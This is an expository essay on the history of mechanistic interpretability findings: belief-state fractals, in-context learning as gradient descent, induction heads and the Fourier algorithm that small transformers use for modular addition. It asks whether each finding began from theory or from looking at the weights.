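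Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the missing algorithm. It was unclear how a transformer could do Bayesian updating, which works through a sequence one symbol at a time, when an attention head draws on all the earlier positions at once. They examined the activations of a transformer trained on Mess3 partway through a layer, after attention but before the neurons. There they found another fractal, clearly different from the one the theory predicted, with a structure they call "previously unexpected".

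They then examined the attention heads. The vectors that a head copied from earlier positions fell into three clusters, one per symbol, pointing to the corners of a triangle. The weight the head gave to each position depended almost entirely on how far back it was, and hardly at all on the symbol there. The head was adding up vectors that pointed in roughly three directions, with less weight on those from more distant positions.

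This suggested a limited kind of updating, in which the head combines separate corrections from each earlier symbol:

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position *d*, and $z_s$ is the symbol at position *s*. The formula starts with the belief one would hold before seeing any symbols. For each symbol, it adds the change that symbol would justify if it were the only evidence. It leaves out effects that depend on how the symbols combine, which a head that copies from each position separately cannot provide.

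Piotrowski and colleagues used this formula to calculate in detail what the network should contain. Attention should be multiplied by 1 − 3*x* with each step back, where *x* is the probability that Mess3 moves from its current state to a particular other one. They trained a network with *x* at 0.15, so the weight on each symbol should be 55% of the weight on the one after it, and the measured pattern agreed closely. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, says in a progress report that the theory also fits the intermediate fractals well, though not perfectly.

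The paper's abstract stresses how much its theory can predict. An earlier abstract, for *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* by Piotrowski and colleagues, begins with the unexplained fractals, then describes the process that forms them, and only then connects this to equations. That order fits the word "unexpected" in the later paper and is probably closer to what happened. If so, even in the strongest case for theory, people found the algorithm by observation. But they knew from the theory that the second fractal was the wrong one, and without the theory they would have had much less reason to investigate.

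### Learning from examples as gradient descent

Another case began with a guess about the algorithm itself. A language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, even though its weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposed that the model does something equivalent to training a small model on the examples by gradient descent as it reads. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the error changes with each weight, then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it.

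The simplest setting is linear regression. A prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, of size *r*, to reduce its average squared error (halved, as is conventional) on the examples. Its prediction for the new input is then

$$\frac{r}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

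An attention head can also compute this. It compares the new input with each earlier input and uses the results as weights in a sum of the answers. The head has to be linear, without the usual softmax step that makes the weights positive and forces them to add up to one.

For instance, suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new input is 3. The head weights the examples by 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, then adds 3 × 2 and 6 × 4 to get 30. With a step size of 0.4 and two examples, it multiplies this by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 and outputs 6. Gradient descent with the same step size moves the slope of the line from 0 to 2, so it also gives 6.

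Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down attention weights that carry out such a step, and then trained models on regression problems. Many sets of weights produce the same output, because only certain products of the weight matrices affect it. After allowing for this, they found that the trained weights matched the ones they had built by hand. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it concerns the computation itself.

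The guess needed a correction for some of the trained models. According to *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), von Oswald's team found that several attention layers can improve on plain gradient descent by adjusting for the curvature of the error. The trained models used a simple version of this adjustment and learned substantially faster as a result. So the team used theory to find the right family of algorithms, and experiments to find which one the networks had learned.

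The guess may have worked partly because the network had few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves roughly the claim in its title for a single layer of linear attention. If training works well, such a layer should end up close to that optimum. Shai and colleagues also relied on a theory of the best possible performance. In both cases the researchers could work out what a good solution looks like because they had written the task themselves.

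The result is harder to extend to ordinary language models, as Shen and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Von Oswald's models were trained only to learn from examples, while a pretrained language model acquires in-context learning as it learns to continue all sorts of text. Its attention also normally includes the softmax step. Showing that a model's answers match those of a gradient step wouldn't be enough to show that it uses gradient descent, because different algorithms often give similar answers on easy tasks. Shuffling the examples would be a better test. The formula above adds up the examples, so their order cannot change its prediction, and a model whose answers change with the order cannot be computing exactly that formula. Researchers have kept extending the idea to more realistic attention, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025)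 proposes only that transformers "may" classify examples by a related method.

A competing theory has also had successes in small networks. Simplex treats in-context learning as updating beliefs about which source a text comes from. It trained networks on sequences of tosses from 29 coins with different biases, then gave them tosses from a fair coin. If the theory is right, a network should at first treat a chance run of heads as evidence of a biased coin, so its predictions should get worse before they get better. Simplex observed this pattern. Belief updating and gradient descent needn't conflict, because belief updating mainly describes what the network keeps track of, and gradient descent describes how it computes an answer. But each group found support for the idea it started with, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a confirmed prediction as a complete explanation.

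### Where the two views part

People on both sides could accept all these results and still expect different things of other discoveries, especially discoveries of algorithms. If looking closely is enough to begin, researchers should sometimes work out an algorithm from the weights when nobody had proposed it, as Piotrowski's team seems to have done with its attention heads. If a search needs a prior concept, these cases should turn out to depend on a guess that somebody had already made. The guess has to be about what this kind of network does, since general background knowledge shouldn't count, and there should be some sign of it from before the decisive plot.

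They also disagree about whether a tool can supply the variable. Piotrowski and colleagues displayed both fractals using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and needs no labels. Someone who had never heard of belief states could have made the same plots, but might not have known what the intricate triangle represented. The published plots are easier to read because the researchers coloured each point by its true belief. Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching the activations of real language models for self-similar shapes like these, but expect this to be difficult because the fractal was noisy even in Shai's small network.

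Newer tools also rely on assumptions. According to Simplex, sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a network's activations are built from many separate features, few of them active at a time, whereas the belief states in Simplex's experiments form a continuous shape. In the comments on Wentworth's 2023 post, a reader asked whether such methods had now found the right units. Wentworth, apparently, replied that he hadn't studied them closely enough to be confident.

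The remaining disagreement is about goals. Shai's team knew the hidden states because it had chosen the model that generated the data, and its largest example had only five states. The researchers say that for natural language the belief states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, and that nobody could calculate the true belief states to compare with the network's. In July 2025 Simplex was still working towards large language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that other methods had worked on artificially simple systems but failed on real language models.

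Someone who favours looking first can reply that this counts against theories built on small tasks, and that a goal might turn up unexpectedly, as the high-low frequency detectors did. Wentworth would answer that a vague concept makes it hard to recognise a goal even after finding it. Some years before his 2023 post, he tried a very simplified version of the search. He looked for a naive Bayes model, one of the simplest kinds of probabilistic reasoning, embedded in a set of equations describing how *E. coli* bacteria move towards food. The mathematics was easy enough, but the answer was extremely unstable because his definition left too much open. He concluded that the obvious definitions of an agent leave out conditions that people rely on without noticing, and that nobody yet knows what all of those conditions are.

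## How induction heads were found

An induction head is an attention head that continues a phrase the text has already used. If "James Bond" appears once and "James" appears again later, the head raises the score for "Bond". Induction heads are useful for comparing the two views because researchers were trying to explain an algorithm and could check their explanation against the weights of a very small network.

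Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in December 2021. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made a much larger claim about what such heads do in big language models. The evidence about who guessed what is quite different for the two papers.

### "James Bond", step by step

Suppose a model reads "James Bond ordered a drink, and the barman greeted James", with each word as one token, and has to predict the next word.

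In the first layer, a previous-token head copies a record of the preceding token into each position. The vector at "Bond" then encodes both that the current token is "Bond" and that the previous one was "James". The record has its own directions in the residual stream, so later layers can read it separately.

The induction head is in the second layer. At the final "James", it compares the current token with the record of the preceding token at every earlier position. The record at "Bond" matches, so the head attends strongly to that position and copies its token, which raises the logit for "Bond".

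A single layer can't do this. An attention head scores each pair of positions using only the vectors at those two positions, and in the first layer these contain little more than the tokens themselves. If $t_i$ is the current token, $t_j$ an earlier one and *W* a table of how well any two tokens match, the scores are roughly

$$\text{first-layer head: } t_i^{\top} W\, t_j \qquad\qquad \text{induction head: } t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1}$$

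A first-layer head could match the second "James" to the first, but it needs to attend to the word after the first "James", and nothing about the word "Bond" itself shows that "James" came before it. A previous-token head supplies that information. It has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't read each other's output.

Nanda told AXRP that a name is a rather poor use of the mechanism, because "James" is often followed by a comma or by "said". Long repeated passages, such as an earlier comment quoted in a forum post, suit it better. If a model recognises a repeated string of 30 tokens after the first five, it can predict the other 25 almost perfectly.

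### A theory of how heads combine

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no more than two layers and no neurons, only attention heads. They rewrote the usual equations in a form that gives the same output but is easier to interpret. A head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, and these affect the model only through two products:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_O W_V$$

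The first product, which the paper calls the QK circuit, determines which positions the head draws on. The second, the OV circuit, determines how information from those positions affects the output. In a one-layer model, the researchers could multiply out each product into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, but each entry has a plain meaning, such as how much an earlier "keep" raises the score for "mind".

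This separation also explained some odd mistakes. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit can record which ending goes with which preposition.

The one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. By the paper's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. These heads raised the score of a word that had already appeared, but only where the training statistics made that word plausible.

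With two layers, a head can also use what an earlier head has written, through its queries (information at the current position), its keys (information at the earlier position) or its values (the information it moves). Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. The induction head in the James Bond example uses K-composition, because the record at "Bond" is part of that position's key.

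They then measured composition in a two-layer model by calculating how strongly each second-layer head reads from the directions that each first-layer head writes to. Only one first-layer head stood out. It mostly drew on the previous token, and several second-layer heads read its output through their keys. When the researchers plotted what these second-layer heads drew on in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they saw that it was often an earlier copy of the word about to come next.

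If the heads really continue repeated sequences, they should do so even when the sequence is meaningless. To test this, the team gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict random tokens, but the heads still attended to the right positions.

The team also checked whether the weights fit the proposed algorithm, which needs a QK circuit that matches identical tokens and an OV circuit that raises the score of whatever token it copies. As a rough test, they looked at the eigenvalues of both circuits. A positive eigenvalue means some mixture of tokens raises the score of that same mixture, so a matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the top on this measure for both circuits.

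Elhage and colleagues considered whether this test was circular, since they had picked the heads for strong K-composition and were testing K-composition again. They answer convincingly that strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, and that their choice of heads didn't require the OV circuits to copy. They admit that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because some matrices that have them still lower the scores of particular tokens.

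### Which came first

The paper presents the theory of composition first, then the measurement, the heads and finally the algorithm. It says the team originally looked at these heads because their K-composition was unusually high. If that is how the discovery happened, theory led the researchers to the right heads. But that account may only describe how they worked through this particular model for the paper.

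A bug makes this history harder to interpret. After publication, the team found that code meant to measure composition in general had measured something closer to whether a second-layer head's query matches the directions into which a first-layer head moves information. An induction head should have exactly this property, so the faulty plot made induction stand out and hid most other composition. In the corrected plot, the link to the previous-token head is still just as important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that draws on the last several tokens. The team was lucky if it first picked out the heads with the faulty code, but it didn't say in its correction when the bug appeared.

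The author contributions don't show whether Olah developed the foundational ideas of the framework before or after he discovered induction heads, either. According to them, he did both, but the framework came out of a year of conversations and experiments among Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah, and it is impossible to separate everyone's part.

The team seems to have found induction heads before it had finished working out how heads compose. The contributions section credits Nanda, who joined after the discovery, with greatly improving the team's thinking about composition, though he could have been helping before he joined.

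The discovery may instead have begun with training curves. According to Olsson's paper, Olah first found a bump, which the team called the "induction bump", in the curve of a two-layer model. The name suggests that he already knew about the heads, but it's weak evidence, because the team could have named the bump long after he noticed it.

Or someone may simply have noticed the heads on a plot. When a passage repeats after 100 tokens, an induction head at each position attends to the token 99 places back. If you plot each position against the earlier positions it attends to, this constant distance appears as a diagonal stripe. Nanda had this stripe in mind when he guessed that the heads were easy to spot.

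Accounts from outside the paper don't add much. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that "a solution emerged" when the team studied a model with two layers of attention heads. This suggests that the team made the discovery by examining the model, but it may only be a summary of the paper. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* is a better source for the original order of discovery, because the team recorded these informal talks while its ideas were still changing. On the page introducing them, the team wrote that its thinking had "evolved a lot" since the first recordings and that the paper had superseded the first couple of talks.

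The written record does not establish whether the theory or the heads came first, but it contains more evidence about how the team found the algorithm. The theory described three ways a second-layer head could use a first-layer head's output, and it didn't imply that a model would use any of them to continue repeated text. Elhage and colleagues found one of the three, V-composition, especially elegant in theory because two heads combined this way behave like a new head. But removing its effects from the two-layer model made the model only slightly worse. Even if the theory came first, the team probably used it to decide where to look and got the idea of what the heads were doing from their observations.

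The team did have some of the right concepts, because other researchers had already described previous-token heads in many transformers. Olsson and colleagues point out that earlier papers on translation and speech recognition contain attention patterns that look somewhat similar to induction heads in retrospect, in which the model attends to the word it is about to translate or the sound it is about to transcribe. Those papers had not described anything as general as an induction head. This somewhat supports the view that people need a concept before they can recognise a mechanism, although the usual way of plotting attention in those older models also made the resemblance hard to see.

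### From a bump to a claim about large models

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes the larger claim that induction heads may produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying cannot account for all of it, so the paper proposes that heads in larger models copy more loosely. They find something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token, and predict something similar to what came after it.

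"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also uses "in-context learning" to mean more than learning a task from examples in a prompt. The paper measures how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure includes every way earlier text helps prediction, so it doesn't isolate any particular skill.

When they plotted this measure over the course of training, it jumped from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. (A nat is a unit of prediction error. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability.) Induction heads formed in the same period, and the bump appeared then too. The bump was the only place where the training curve stopped flattening out smoothly. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never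 got much better at using context.

According to the author contributions, Olah noticed the bump, thought to ask which tokens' predictions changed most across it, and made the connection to in-context learning. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the model became much better at predicting the last part of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". So the claim came from observation, and most of the project consisted of testing it.

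The cleanest test changed the design of the transformer. If one-layer models lack in-context learning because their keys contain no information about the previous token, then supplying that information should fix the problem. The team let each head mix the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a number the model learns during training, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. These results confirmed a prediction from the mechanism. Nanda thinks this evidence is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding which heads count as induction heads. It shows that easier matching on the previous token is enough to produce the jump in small models,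 but it doesn't rule out other methods in large models.

Olsson's team also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time at many points in training. In small models without neurons, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually raised the in-context learning score. The team attributed this to the model getting worse at ordinary prediction after losing a head, which left more for the context to improve.

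The study covered 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, but the team did the ablations only on the small ones because of the cost. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
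| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

These ratings seem fair, perhaps slightly generous in the last column. All the models trained on a given dataset received the same text in the same order, and each was trained only once. The team saved only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one. They also raise a serious alternative explanation, that many mechanisms combining several heads might form during the bump. A large model has room for more of these mechanisms, so induction heads could be the most visible part of a wider change. The last of the paper's six arguments is that what holds in small models probably holds in large ones. Nanda joked on the AXRP podcast that counting this as a separate argument was "kind of cheating", though he believes it.

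For large models, the paper mainly gives examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model could match words across English, French and German, and so helped with translation. Another worked on made-up lists in which each line's label depended on the types of word in it, such as a month followed by an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads passed the random-token test for induction heads, which shows that one head can do both ordinary induction and this more abstract matching. But the team chose these heads because they were interesting, so they are weak evidence of how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

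The paper's list of arguments came fairly late. According to its contributions section, the team ran many rounds of experiments that the paper left out, and Dario Amodei suggested organising it around separate arguments, which several authors then refined together. Nanda recalls that major bugs invalidated results more than once, so the team had to repeat work. This history suggests that the team moved gradually from exploring to testing, rather than planning to test six predictions from the start.

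The authors had expected larger models to gain more from context, but the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for the largest one. The large models were better throughout, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Nanda said on the podcast that this still confused him.

### Looser matching and a narrower claim

Later work supports the existence of induction heads but complicates most other claims about them. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely examples in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and Nanda has mapped them across 40 open models. Other heads, called anti-induction heads, match in the same way but reduce the probability of the token an induction head would copy, and nobody seems sure why.

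The algorithm also varies. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2, where an early head finds a previous copy of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head then moves one place forward. This method uses Q-composition, and the team's own models could not have used it because they did not store positions in the residual stream. Someone who searched GPT-2 only for the James Bond circuit could have missed heads with the same behaviour.

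Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a more basic problem in the kind of small model where the circuit should be simplest. Its method, causal scrubbing, takes all activations that should not matter under a proposed explanation and replaces them with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood's researchers applied this to a two-layer model without neurons, on words where induction tends to help. Running the induction heads on the wrong text raised the model's error from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the information these heads need under the strict account: the current token for the queries, the previous token for the keys, and the token to copy for the values. This recovered just 35% of the lost performance. The queries were the weakest part of the account, and limiting them alone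 reduced recovery to 51%.

Performance recovered to 76% when the researchers let the queries and keys use the last three tokens, and to 86% when they also accounted for some first-layer heads that mostly draw on copies of the current token. Nanda illustrates the benefit of longer matches with a headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", that the article then repeats. The next word is much easier to predict after a second "Red cat found in" than after a second "in" alone.

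This explains why the random-token test did not reveal the problem. In a random sequence from a large vocabulary, one matching token usually identifies the right place, so strict and loose matching give the same answer. Ordinary text often repeats words like "in", and for these the two kinds of matching give different answers. The original team was not badly mistaken, though. Elhage and colleagues had mentioned heads that match on more than one previous token, and when Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote the second paper to guess how well the strict account would do, their guesses were about right. Nanda thinks the strict circuit is real and important but only part of what happens.

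*Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) describes how Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz, Andrew Saxe and colleagues studied why the heads appear so suddenly. The researchers held selected parts of the computation fixed while a small model trained. They traced the sudden change to three processes that have to work together: recording the previous token, matching it to the current one, and copying the answer. Each is of limited use without the others, which helps explain why the improvement is abrupt. The researchers had to know the circuit already to choose which steps to hold fixed.

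The most important revision was to the role of induction heads in in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word". They removed each kind from a range of language models and tested how well the models learned tasks from a few examples. Performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step towards the function-vector mechanism.

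This doesn't directly contradict the earlier ablations, because predicting the 500th token of ordinary text better than the 50th is different from learning a task from examples. But it does count against using the 2022 claim to explain few-shot learning in large models. So does the competing proposal that transformers learn from examples by something like gradient descent. The team had a precise account of what the heads did but a much looser idea of the ability they were supposed to explain.

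## How the Fourier algorithm for modular addition was found

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. To add two numbers modulo 7, you add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. In 2022, after leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. His discovery is easier to reconstruct than the discovery of induction heads, because he did most of the work himself and talked about it soon afterwards.

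The project began with a puzzling result in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables like a multiplication table. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of it right.

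Power and colleagues called this late and often sudden improvement "grokking". Of the changes they tried, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, was particularly good at helping networks generalise. Nanda told AXRP that before a network groks, it does worse on new sums than if it gave every answer the same probability, because its training never required it to give uncertain answers. He had no idea why grokking happened, but he thought he should be able to reverse-engineer such a tiny network.

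### Adding by turning round a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm Fourier multiplication. It treats each number as a rotation. For addition modulo *P*, a full turn of the circle is divided into *P* steps, and the number *a* is a rotation of *a* steps. Making one rotation after the other adds the two numbers, and the sum wraps around at *P* because *P* steps lead back to the starting point.

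A network can store a rotation as a cosine and a sine. Let *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, where the whole number *k* is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers from 0 to *P* − 1 go round the circle once, and at frequency 2 they go round twice.

The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Nanda points out that this is easy for a network to learn, because an embedding is a lookup table and needs only *P* values for each wave, not trigonometry in general.

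The network then has to combine the two rotations, using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This is the hard part, because most of a transformer's operations add things up and these identities need products. The attention heads can multiply, since they weight one quantity by another. The neurons do it less directly. Each neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. If a neuron's total is 0.5 + cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*), its output is roughly

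$$0.71 + 0.70\cos(wa) + 0.70\cos(wb) + 0.43\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$$

The last term is one of the products the network needs. Other neurons can cancel the rest.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. In effect, the network turns back by *c* steps, and the score measures how close this brings it to where it started. The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.

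For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, each step is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is 257.1 degrees and 4 is 205.7 degrees. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, are one step away and score 0.62.

That gap is rather small, and it shrinks as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 113, the neighbours would score 0.998. The network gets round this by adding up the scores from several frequencies:

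| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 1 at each of the three frequencies, for a total of 3. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another, and every wrong answer totals −0.5.

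### A week and a half of staring at weights

The first clue came from Tom Lieberum, who also found induction heads in public models. According to the paper's author contributions, he got grokking to happen in a one-layer transformer and noticed a surprising periodicity inside it. A neuron's activation rises and falls at regular intervals when plotted against the two inputs.

Nanda responded by applying a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list can be rewritten this way, but most need waves of every frequency. Of the 56 frequencies possible with a modulus of 113, only six had any real strength in the network's embedding. This was good evidence that the network itself worked with waves.

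On AXRP, Nanda said that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining his account of it. By the time of the interview, it seemed to him the obvious way for a network to do modular addition, but he said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He gave the interview while the paper was still under review, so his memory of the work was recent.

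Nanda took on the project because he was on holiday and the puzzle interested him. He has said that he worked out its relevance to AI alignment afterwards.

By this report's definitions, the algorithm was a bottom-up finding. The team knew from the task that the network had to produce the sum, but none of them seems to have proposed beforehand that it would do so by multiplying sines and cosines. The waves suggested the Fourier transform, which made the rest of the weights readable. Nanda still needed a great deal of background knowledge, since someone who had never met the Fourier transform might not have made sense of the same plots. He also credits the mentoring he received at Anthropic, above all from Chris Olah, and says the investigation would never have happened without it.

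### What people could have known beforehand

Someone could have guessed the encoding from an earlier plot. In January 2022, Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition modulo 97. The numbers formed a ring, and adding 8 to a number gave the next one along it. A single frequency of 12 would produce this, since 8 × 12 is 96, so adding 8 would move a number 96/97 of a full turn, to the point next to where it started. Power and colleagues remarked that such networks tend to arrange numbers in circles or cylinders, but did not say how a network might use the arrangement to add.

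That May, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) published clearer pictures in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. They trained a toy network that adds the vectors for its two inputs and passes the sum to a few further layers, called the decoder. When each vector had only two numbers, so that they could plot it directly, the vectors for the inputs to modular addition formed a circle. They also used principal component analysis to plot a transformer's embedding at different stages of training, and structure appeared in the plot at about the time the transformer began to generalise.

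Liu and colleagues also developed a theory of why structure helps in ordinary addition. Suppose the vectors for 6 and 8 have the same sum as those for 5 and 9. The decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so once it has learned 6 + 8 it will get 5 + 9 right without having seen it. From this they predicted that networks need about 40% of the addition table to find the right arrangement of vectors, and their prediction matched experiments. The theory treats the decoder as a black box, so it explains why a good arrangement generalises but not how the network gets from two points on a circle to an answer.

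Nanda's paper cites Liu and colleagues, mainly on when grokking occurs. It is unclear whether he had their circular encoding in mind when he first looked at the weights. If he did, he had a guess about the encoding, but he still had to discover that the network used several frequencies and work out how it formed the products and read off the answer.

The trigonometric identities had been known for much longer, and mathematicians routinely use Fourier analysis to study addition modulo *P*. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that later work proved the solution maximises the margin, which is roughly the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given size. A theorist could therefore have predicted much of the network's behaviour, as Shai's team predicted its fractal.

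Nanda told AXRP that he knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the algorithm independently. He mentioned this to show that finding it didn't require a fluke of inspiration. He didn't say whether the researcher worked it out on paper or from a trained network. Only a derivation on paper would support the view that theory should come first. I wouldn't rely much on this anecdote either way without an account from the researcher.

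### Testing the algorithm

The network that Nanda studied most closely had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its embedding contained six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The choice of frequencies seems arbitrary, and other training runs produce different ones.

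Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the algorithm could reproduce the network's output scores (logits). They approximated the logits as a sum of five cosines, one per frequency, and fitted only the strength of each. This explained 95% of the variance. They had already seen the five frequencies in the weights, so the test was not fully independent. But there are more than 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of two inputs and an answer, and five adjustable numbers could not fit them this well by luck.

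Most individual neurons fitted the account too. For 433 of the 512, waves of a single frequency and their products explained at least 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations. Replacing those activations with the fitted waves increased the network's error by only 3%.

The ablations were a harder test. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the key frequencies, the error fell by 70%, so the parts that the algorithm didn't explain were apparently noise, perhaps left over from memorisation. They also deleted the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the five cosines and five sines. The error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 or so that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

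For these ablations, Nanda's team ran the network on every possible pair, put the results in one table, and removed waves from the table. Nanda said on AXRP that this is a strange thing to do and that people could reasonably object to it. It is also impossible for a language model, because nobody can list every text. Few networks have had as much of their behaviour explained as this one, but some details are still not understood, including why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons barely use.

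Knowing the algorithm also let the team explain grokking. They measured two kinds of error at saved stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is its error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between then and about pass 9,400, its accuracy on new sums stayed poor, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was relying more on the Fourier algorithm, but its memorised answers still kept its accuracy on new sums low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

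So the sudden improvement came from a gradual process. But nobody could have used these measures to predict it, because you need to know which frequencies the finished network uses to calculate them. Daniel Filan raised a version of this problem on the podcast when he asked what happens if you don't know which circuits to look for. Nanda accepted the related criticism that the measures have no threshold for when a change will matter.

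*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses persistent homology, a method for finding loops and holes in a cloud of points, to detect a loop forming in the network's representations as it groks. This requires less information in advance because researchers don't have to supply the frequencies, though they still have to think of looking for a loop.

### The algorithm becomes a guess about other networks

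After Nanda's result, anyone studying a similar network could start by guessing that it used the same kind of algorithm, and this guess was often right. For example, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports such an algorithm in a recurrent network trained on modular addition. Interventions on the network's weights showed that the Fourier frequencies mattered for accuracy.

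Fourier analysis gave less neat results for other operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a few key frequencies often dominate in networks trained on modular addition, but that networks trained on multiplication often show a different pattern, with weights made up mainly of cosines or mainly of sines.

A point that Power and colleagues had made in passing offers a possible explanation. If you leave out zero and write the other numbers as powers of a suitable base, you can multiply modulo a prime by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network could multiply by running the Fourier algorithm on the exponents. Its waves would look smooth only if you put the numbers in order of their exponents. In the usual order, each wave would be symmetric or antisymmetric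 about zero, and so would contain only cosines or only sines. A researcher who expected a few clean frequencies in the usual order might conclude that the network was doing something quite different.

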